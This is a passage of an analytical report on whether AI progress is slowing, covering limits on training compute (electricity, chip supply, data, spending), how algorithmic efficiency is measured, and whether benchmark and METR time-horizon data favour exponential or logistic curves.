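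Once training runs stop getting longer, compute growth falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster, which they could do by building clusters more quickly or spreading a run over several sites. The limit on run length is also less fixed than a physical limit, because it depends on how fast everything else improves. If algorithmic efficiency only doubled each year, the best run length would be about a year. A slowdown in one input would therefore make longer runs worthwhile, which would partly offset the slowdown.

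### Electricity

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would take the largest run to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used. For each possible bottleneck, it estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest run this would allow:

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
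| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within each training step | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible, and that power would probably become the first constraint.

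The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing up to 27 MW, including cooling. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to reduce the power needed by a factor of four, shorter number formats by a factor of two and longer runs by a factor of three. Power would then need to grow only about 200-fold, to 6 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reached a similar scale by extrapolation, projecting that the leading system in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW.

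If one site cannot get that much electricity, a company can split the run among several. The chips would have to exchange results between sites after each step, but Epoch AI estimates that even a network spanning the United States could do this fast enough. Companies can also build their own gas or solar plants in under two years. Delays are a more serious obstacle than the cost of power, which would be about 40% of the cost of the chips in 2030. Connecting a new plant to the American grid takes about five years, and building a transmission line takes about ten.

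Companies have since obtained power faster than the study's central estimates implied. The study estimated that the best-supplied American company would have about 8 GW for a single training run in 2030. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later, and some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026, although only part of that is for training.

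The largest known site, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. In nine months at 40% of peak speed, it could complete a training run of about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is already within the study's range for a single campus in 2030. The record for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, by early 2029 a single site would have the 20 million H100-equivalents needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But Meta's planned Hyperion site would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months. At that slower pace, a single site would reach 20 million in 2030.

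### Making the chips

The study assumed that one laboratory could get at most about a fifth of the world's chips, so a laboratory with 20 million H100-equivalents would require a world total of about 100 million. It projected that AI chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. The main constraints were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into a finished chip.

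By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly two-thirds of them that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027, three years before it would be needed according to the study. Total computing power could grow faster than the number of chips because each new generation is more powerful than the last.

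Manufacturers could expand quickly partly because AI chips used little of the industry's most advanced capacity. In 2024, Nvidia's projected H100 output needed only about 5% of the silicon wafers from the relevant production line at TSMC, its main manufacturer. Using all of TSMC's advanced capacity for AI chips until 2030 would have made the largest possible training run about ten times the study's main estimate. But that capacity can be reallocated only once. After that, growth depends on new factories, which take four to five years to plan and build, and the study expected advanced wafer production to grow by only 5–20% a year. Growth in chip supply could therefore slow abruptly after several steady years, with little warning in the sales figures.

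Moving data between chips could become a problem earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, beyond which chips would spend more and more time waiting for data from one another. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will reach that point in late 2027. Developers might get past the limit by processing many more examples in each training step, if this does not make training less effective.

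### Running out of text

The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times as many as the largest known training set of the time. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a widely used rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both should grow in the same proportion. Training on 30 times as much data would therefore require a model 30 times as large and 900 times as much compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers would use up the web's text around 2029.

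*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the shortage will come sooner. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network at a time, need less compute to reach a given performance but more tokens for each active parameter. The post estimates that a very sparse model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly three times the text on the indexed web.

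Developers can also repeat their data. In experiments cited in the post, training on the same text up to five times worked nearly as well as having five times as much text, although a commenter doubted that this holds for today's much larger datasets. The 2024 study projected that images, audio and video would triple the available data, and text written by AI models might add far more. In some post-training, models learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers, which uses a lot of compute and little human text. Developers short of data can still train with more compute, but the extra compute is less useful and so harder to justify to investors.

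### Paying for it

Higher spending has supplied most of the growth in training compute, so a limit on money would slow that growth more than any other limit. Epoch AI expected AI companies' capital spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Suppose it reached that level in 2027 and compute then grew fourfold a year. If price-performance improved by 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, reaching about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a seventh of world output. Spending that high is hard to imagine unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

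Spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year. At that pace, $1 trillion in 2026 would reach over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can spend more than their cash flow for a while by borrowing or selling shares, but lenders and shareholders will eventually want to see revenue.

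Revenue has so far grown fast enough to keep them interested. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that Epoch AI called almost certainly unsustainable. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year while their cost grows 2.35-fold. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the post considers implausible without a transformative commercial success. If spending stopped growing, computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022–2028 would take another 22 years.

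A commenter on the post thought this too pessimistic, arguing that chip production would keep expanding after spending levelled off and that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink. The commenter expected total growth of 1.56-fold a year, so the same 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. In both forecasts, compute keeps growing exponentially at a slower rate, without a ceiling.

### Earlier forecasts of a slowdown

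In its 2018 post *AI and Compute*, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. It saw good reasons to think the trend could continue in the short term. Had compute kept growing at that rate from GPT-3 in 2020, the largest run would have used 14 times as much compute as GPT-4's by March 2023 and about 150 times as much as Grok 4's by July 2025.

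Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in 2022 that the trend could not last. They calculated that if it continued, a single training run would cost more than US GDP before the end of the decade. They expected cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties to slow growth and push researchers towards more efficient methods.

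They were right about the old rate, which had already ended. Epoch AI later fitted trends to the largest training runs from 2010 to May 2024 and found strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. That estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute. Including them lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold. One plausible explanation for the slowdown is that early researchers used much less compute than they could easily get, and growth slowed when larger runs began to need dedicated clusters.

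But the slower exponential growth has lasted much longer than readers of the CSET projection might have expected. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at fourfold growth a year gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10²⁵ for that December, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that the two models used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. Grok 4 later used 25 times as much as GPT-4. Growth did slow in 2018, but a forecaster who took that slowdown for the upper half of a logistic curve would have set the ceiling far too low.

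Another round of forecasts came in the autumn of 2024, when press reports said that larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing returns and that scaling was over. GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5 seemed to confirm this. The reports were partly right about OpenAI's largest pretraining runs, since GPT-5's was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but they were wrong about demand for compute. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in 2025.

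In a more recent forecast, Epoch AI expects the next slowdown to come from longer delays between investments. Investors will not commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once, so they fund one step, wait for the returns and then decide on the next. Larger steps take longer. A laboratory can rent chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the delay. At the recent growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer delays would move that to about 2035, which implies average growth of about 50% a year.

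Epoch AI acknowledges that the added delay might be only half as long. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The slowdown had not begun at OpenAI by 2026, when it planned to spend $50 billion on compute, three times as much as the year before.

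## Algorithmic efficiency and whether it is levelling off

If growth in training compute slows, better algorithms could still keep effective compute growing. Forecasters know less about algorithmic efficiency than about chips or money because it has no natural unit to count. Researchers infer efficiency gains by dividing the compute developers needed to reach a fixed level of performance in one year by the compute they needed to reach it in a later year.

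The result depends on which level they fix. In this invented example, all four rows compare the same two training methods:

| Target | FLOP, 2020 method | FLOP, 2025 method | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest score on general text | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 3× | 1.25× |
| High score on general text | 9 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 30× | 2.0× |
| High score on maths problems | 3 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 200× | 2.9× |
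| Very high score on maths problems | out of reach | 10²¹ | undefined | – |

The gain is larger in the second row than in the first because the higher score takes bigger training runs, where the new method is further ahead. It is larger still in the third row because the 2025 developers chose data with more mathematics in it. The last row has no ratio because the old method's score levels off below the target however much compute it gets. Each row is a correct measurement, but a forecaster would expect a ninefold gain over a decade from extending the first row and a 40,000-fold gain from extending the third.

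### Estimates since 2012

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that drew wide attention to deep learning, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Efficiency had therefore grown about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fitted a statistical model to about a hundred image classifiers and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or 2.5-fold growth a year.

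The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Over ten years, a 14-month halving time would give a 380-fold gain, and a 5-month halving time would give a 17-million-fold gain.

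Even that interval may be too narrow. It comes from a statistical model that assumes efficiency grows exponentially over time and that all developers in a given year have equally good software. Epoch AI now calls the assumption of equal software clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that compute and measured efficiency are correlated across AI models, and that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. The exponential assumption matters more for whether progress is saturating, because the model will produce an exponential growth rate even if progress is slowing. The eight-month figure alone is therefore no evidence against a logistic curve.

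More recent estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that level by each date, then fits a line to these minimums. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The error bars on the pretraining estimates it collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

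The newest figures measure something different from the earlier ones, so the rise from 1.7-fold to 60-fold is not clear evidence of acceleration. They include post-training, and they describe how little compute a developer needs to catch up with a level that others have already reached. A latecomer can save compute by copying known methods and training on text written by a stronger model, which the first developer to reach that level cannot do. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which was trained to imitate a larger model, BERT, and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the compute.

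Tenfold efficiency growth a year is also hard to reconcile with the models' designs. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI considers two explanations. A few changes may bring gains that grow with the size of training runs, and much of the progress may come from better data.

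### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the first explanation. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, measuring how much more compute the model needed each time to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the Transformer design itself, reduced it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced after 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, so studies that combine individual gains this way can overstate the total.

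They then trained both types of network at many sizes, up to about 30 million parameters, and fitted the pretraining loss *L* as a function of training compute *C*:

L − 1.9 = A C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or *C*^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with *C* FLOP, so the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as *C*^0.39. In the experiments, this advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. Transformers with 2017-era components had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed it.

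Gundlach and his co-authors extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Transformers instead of LSTMs | 352 |
| Dividing compute between model size and data by the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The total implies that efficiency has grown 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two changes account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes the second change as the correction of a mistake, and developers can make that correction only once.

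This total is uncertain because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the extrapolation covers another four orders of magnitude. The total falls to 485 if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller, and rises to 35,860 if it is 25% larger. The share that depends on scale may also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture of experts is worth a constant factor of two, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

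When efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a lab trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the design. According to Gundlach et al., the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays at a constant factor of two. A forecaster using the LSTM baseline could therefore find steady exponential progress even though the design never changed.

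### Better data

Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued for the second explanation, partly on the grounds that two data-labelling companies each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI laboratories. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han took a published model-building recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have been an unfair measure for models trained on different data.

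At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, as adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they multiply to a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Better models alone raised efficiency by 24% a year. This agrees fairly well with Gundlach and his co-authors, who also found that changes to the Transformer since 2017 improved efficiency little at small scale.

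Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models hardly mattered. Much of it made larger training runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting the work into memory, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure that benefit. The gains from data may also shrink at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, so its developers must choose its training text carefully, while a large one can learn something even from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it. Forethought cites a study claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

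Part of the apparent gain from data may also come from using it better. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained many times over on the same text. With more text and fewer repetitions, the same model would have learned faster even if the text were no better. Gundlach guesses that quality alone accounted for a factor of two to four.

Data has the most obvious potential ceiling of any part of algorithmic progress. Developers can select the best of the existing text only once, and after that they need new text. Patel and Han write that if AI-generated text helps only a little, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall. They did not test this, and they say they have no active reason to expect it.

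### If compute slows down

If efficiency gains depend on scale, slower compute growth also slows them. In the mixture-of-experts example, compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, about as fast as price-performance improves, efficiency would grow 12% a year under the same relationship.

Forethought uses an earlier version of the Gundlach paper to compare efficiency gains with growing and constant compute. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold when compute grew as it did historically, but 155-fold when compute was held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Measured in orders of magnitude, holding compute constant halves the progress. Nearly all of the remaining progress comes from the switch to Transformers, so progress at that scale has been even slower since then.

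Davidson accepts that scale inflates measured progress but thinks the distortion is small in AI companies' own figures. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so it records a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should also train a model with its 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. The two figures are fairly close because compute only tripled between the measurements, and companies that compare methods every few months would see a smaller difference.

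Frequent comparisons credit each new method only with its advantage at the scale of the day. They leave out later growth in that advantage because both models in the next comparison already use the method. By Gundlach et al.'s figures, the Transformer would be credited with a gain of about 77-fold, its estimated advantage at 2017 compute, instead of 352-fold.

This answers the objection to the companies' figures if they do measure progress this way. Davidson is guessing that they do, and he asks them to publish the data. The objection still applies to the long public series, whose baselines are many years old. Algorithmic progress would also still depend on growth in compute, because if compute stopped growing, developers might never notice a method that looks useless in small training runs. However, Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year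 without much growth in training compute. Improvements in data would explain this better than a few algorithms whose benefits grow with scale.

### Fixed targets and their floors

The cleanest way to look for saturation is to keep the target the same and watch how fast people improve on it. But a fixed target must show diminishing gains eventually, because reaching it always costs something. Suppose a training run takes 100 minutes, of which 5 are unavoidable, and researchers halve the rest every year. After *t* years, their speed relative to the start is

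100 / (5 + 95 × 2^(−t)) = 20 / (1 + 19 × 2^(−t))

If a run takes 100 minutes, 5 of them unavoidable, and researchers halve the removable part every year, the speedup follows exactly a logistic curve with a ceiling of 20. The yearly gains shrink from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold within five years, even though the researchers remain equally productive. Meanwhile, the rest of the field moves on to larger models. In a run with 100,000 minutes of removable work and the same 5 unavoidable minutes, halving the removable part still nearly doubles the speed ten years later.

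The best-documented case in AI is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, and every run uses the same training text and eight H100 chips. METR, which evaluates AI systems, analysed the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 (METR, 2026). The record fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in that time, a 31-fold improvement.

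That is more than sixfold a year, but much of the gain came from catching up with existing techniques. When METR sorted the records by the source of their ideas, techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6. Measured from the original GPT-2 of 2019, efficiency per FLOP has grown only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Gundlach points out that this is close to the 1.58-fold a year his experiments imply for 10¹⁸ FLOP.

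Progress in the contest has already appeared to level off once, then resumed. According to the contest's public table of records, the best time was about 3 minutes in January 2025 and still 2.8 minutes in late August. Applying the formula for a logistic ceiling to those two times and the original 45 minutes gives a fastest possible time of 2.8 minutes, which would have meant that progress was over. By March 2026, the record was half that. Once the catching-up ended, contestants had to find new ideas, and a third of the later records came from inventions, compared with one of the first twenty.

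Training time must have a floor somewhere below 1.43 minutes. As runs get shorter, loading the data and preparing the software take up a larger share of the time, and better learning methods don't shorten those steps. Gundlach nevertheless thinks that training could become several orders of magnitude more efficient before a plateau, especially if the rules allowed larger design changes. AI agents may also change the pace of improvement. By April 2026 they shared the credit for four records, all with fairly modest ideas, although one agent found a setting that the software had been ignoring for months.

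METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects seven series with fixed targets, including the speedrun. As of August 2026, none showed a clear acceleration from AI, and their shapes differed:

| Series | Earlier progress | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the chess engine Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year from 2013 | Much the same |
| Speed of Gurobi, a program for optimisation problems | Some programs of this type once doubled in speed yearly | 1.4-fold over four releases, 2022–2025 |
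| Exponent for multiplying large matrices (lower is better) | 2.81 to 2.38, 1969–1990 | 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 |
| Compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia | Occasional records since 2006 | No record since October 2023 |

The shape of Stockfish's progress also depends on the unit used to measure it. Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of *d* points means an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) against the weaker player. A steady gain of 50 points a year is therefore a straight line in Elo, exponential growth in the odds and a logistic curve in the expected score against a fixed opponent. All three describe the same progress, but only the expected score has a ceiling, because it cannot exceed 100%.

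### Algorithms that cannot improve

Classical computer science has proofs that certain methods are as good as possible, which AI lacks. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced 113 families of algorithms, each solving one exact problem such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a network. Just under half the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average.

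The share of algorithm families with an improvement in a given decade fell from 33% in the 1970s to 7% in the 2010s. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) compared each family's best algorithm with the fewest steps any algorithm could need. The two matched, apart from constant factors, in 64% of families and were close in another 15%. Much of the slowdown may therefore have happened because little improvement beyond constant factors was left to find. There is even less room to reduce memory use, since *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly 80% of families had never improved on the memory use of their first algorithm.

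Progress towards these ceilings rarely follows an S-curve. One example is the problem of finding which order of multiplying a chain of *n* matrices takes the least computation. Trying every order takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. In 1973 a new method reduced this to about n³, and in 1981 another reduced it to about n log n. For a thousand matrices, the second improvement alone cuts the number of steps by a factor of roughly 100,000. In 1991 a proof showed that no method could do better. A chart of this history has two jumps and then a flat line, and a forecaster working between the jumps would have had no sign that another was coming.

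A long period without improvement also doesn't show whether a family of algorithms has reached its limit. By 1968, researchers had an algorithm that could compare two sequences of length n, such as strands of DNA, in about n² steps. Two teams showed that this is essentially optimal only in 2015, and their result depends on an unproved conjecture. Several other lower bounds also rest on conjectures, and if one of those is false, a family that seems to have reached its limit may still have room to improve.

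Efficiency gains in classical algorithms also depend on scale. Sherry and Thompson found that the median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand elements, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. For nearest-neighbour search, the total gain rises from 15-fold to about 4-million-fold as the problem grows from a hundred elements to a hundred million. So even where researchers know the optimum, the ceiling on efficiency varies with problem size.

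### Logistic or exponential?

No public data series gives good grounds for preferring a logistic curve to an exponential one for the efficiency of AI training as a whole, because the long-run estimates are too imprecise to tell the two apart. The interval that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published for the doubling time includes both 8 months and 14 months, so a slowdown from one to the other could have gone unnoticed. If efficiency follows a logistic curve, a slowdown of that size would mean it has already reached 43% of its ceiling.

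The evidence for an exponential trend is not strong either. The language-model estimates partly assume one, and if Gundlach et al. are right, much of the trend's regularity came from growth in compute. The series that flatten measure progress on narrow targets, and progress on the speedrun soon resumed after it flattened. Forecasters can reasonably extend recent efficiency growth for a few years with wide margins, but they should make at least part of it depend on growth in compute.

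To detect a real ceiling, researchers would need to test each year's methods at several scales, on targets that older methods can still reach. AI companies probably have such data. The little that is public does not suggest levelling off, because OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

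## What measured capability shows

Chips, compute and better algorithms matter to a forecast only because they are expected to produce more capable AI. Researchers can also measure capability directly, by giving models tasks and counting how many they complete. These measurements are hard to use as evidence of a slowdown, because scores on most tests follow an S-curve whether or not progress is slowing.

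A test score cannot exceed 100%. Suppose that ability and difficulty share one scale, and that a model answers a question correctly with probability σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In this invented example, every question on the test has a difficulty of 4:

| Year | Steady ability | Score | Doubling ability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
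| 1 | 2 | 12% | 2 | 12% |
| 2 | 3 | 27% | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 8 | 98% |
| 4 | 5 | 73% | 16 | 100% |
| 5 | 6 | 88% | 32 | 100% |
| 6 | 7 | 95% | 64 | 100% |

When ability rises by one unit a year, the test score follows a logistic curve exactly, even though growth in ability never slows. When ability doubles every year, the score flattens even sooner. Researchers call a test saturated once the best models score near its maximum. The plateau is a property of the test, even when harder questions delay it or faulty questions make scores level off below 100%.

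### Scales without a top

METR's time horizon avoids the problem by measuring models in units of human working time, which have no maximum. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The tasks came from software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and ranged from small steps to research problems that take an expert about eight hours. For each model, METR fits

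p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task, *t* is the time a person needs for it, and β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80% success. If β is 1, the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. A horizon of two hours means the model can replace two hours of human work half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person.

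The original data showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons accounted for 98% of the variation. In January 2026, METR enlarged the test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the newer models:

| Model | Released | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
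| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |

On the new suite, horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On the old suite, the doubling times are 165 and 109 days. Growth has been faster since 2024 on both suites, but the rate depends on the choice of tasks.

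The human-time scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In its estimates, difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved at a constant rate would move quickly through the easier range and then appear to slow down, even if there were no ceiling on its capability.

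Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) uses benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. Because some models are tested on both old and new benchmarks, the index can keep rising after the old ones saturate. Its units are arbitrary, and the statistical model determines their spacing. As with Elo ratings in chess, the same steady progress looks linear or exponential depending on the unit, so whether the ECI is "really" exponential has no clear answer. But a ceiling in the underlying ability would still flatten the index.

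### A logistic fit to time horizons

Kwa and colleagues considered an S-curve for the time horizon and concluded that its inflection point would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues, at the Wharton School, disputed this in February 2026. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that were the best available when released, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

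They also proposed a model with separate parts for the basic language model and for reasoning, the ability that developers train into models so that they work through a problem before answering:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here *d* is the release date, *b* the base capability and *r* the reasoning capability, which is zero for models without reasoning. γ₁ and γ₂ set the weight of each part. When *b* and *r* are both fitted as logistic curves, the inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base capability grew until scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then took over just in time to keep the total rising. Growth would end unless another breakthrough followed, as in the paper's theorem about products of logistic curves.

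They compared five curves by mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the fitted and measured horizons. The units must be square minutes, since in hours even the smallest error would be larger than any horizon in the data. Taking the square root gives a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) | What the fit optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
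| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 | Squared error in minutes |
| Two-part model, logistic | 203.69 | 14 | Success on individual tasks |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 | Squared error in logarithms |
| Two-part model, flexible spline | 511.80 | 23 | Success on individual tasks |
| Two-part model, exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 | Success on individual tasks |

The single logistic curve scores much better than the others in the table, but it is also the only one fitted to the table's measure, squared error in minutes. That measure depends almost entirely on the longest horizons. Missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds 29 to the total, while missing the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 20% adds about 1,200. When errors are measured in logarithms, the GPT-4 error counts 14 times as much as the other. METR's method therefore fits one growth rate to all six years, while the logistic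 fit depends mostly on the five models released in 2025.

The horizons of those five models, in order of release, were 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. That is close to a straight line, which resembles the middle of a logistic curve, where growth has stopped accelerating and has not yet slowed. But five noisy points on an exponential can also look nearly straight. METR's January update lists old-suite horizons for eight models. When both curves are fitted to these by squared error in minutes, the typical error is about 10 minutes for the exponential and 7 for the logistic curve. Since the logistic curve has an extra parameter, this is a slight advantage, much smaller than the gap between 18 and 5.

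Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they test every curve on the data used to fit it. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and offer their curve as a competing hypothesis. Their stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to make a rigorous forecast.

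### What happened next

The fitted curve implies a ceiling that later measurements can test. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The models released on either side of that point had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the implied ceiling is around 200 minutes.

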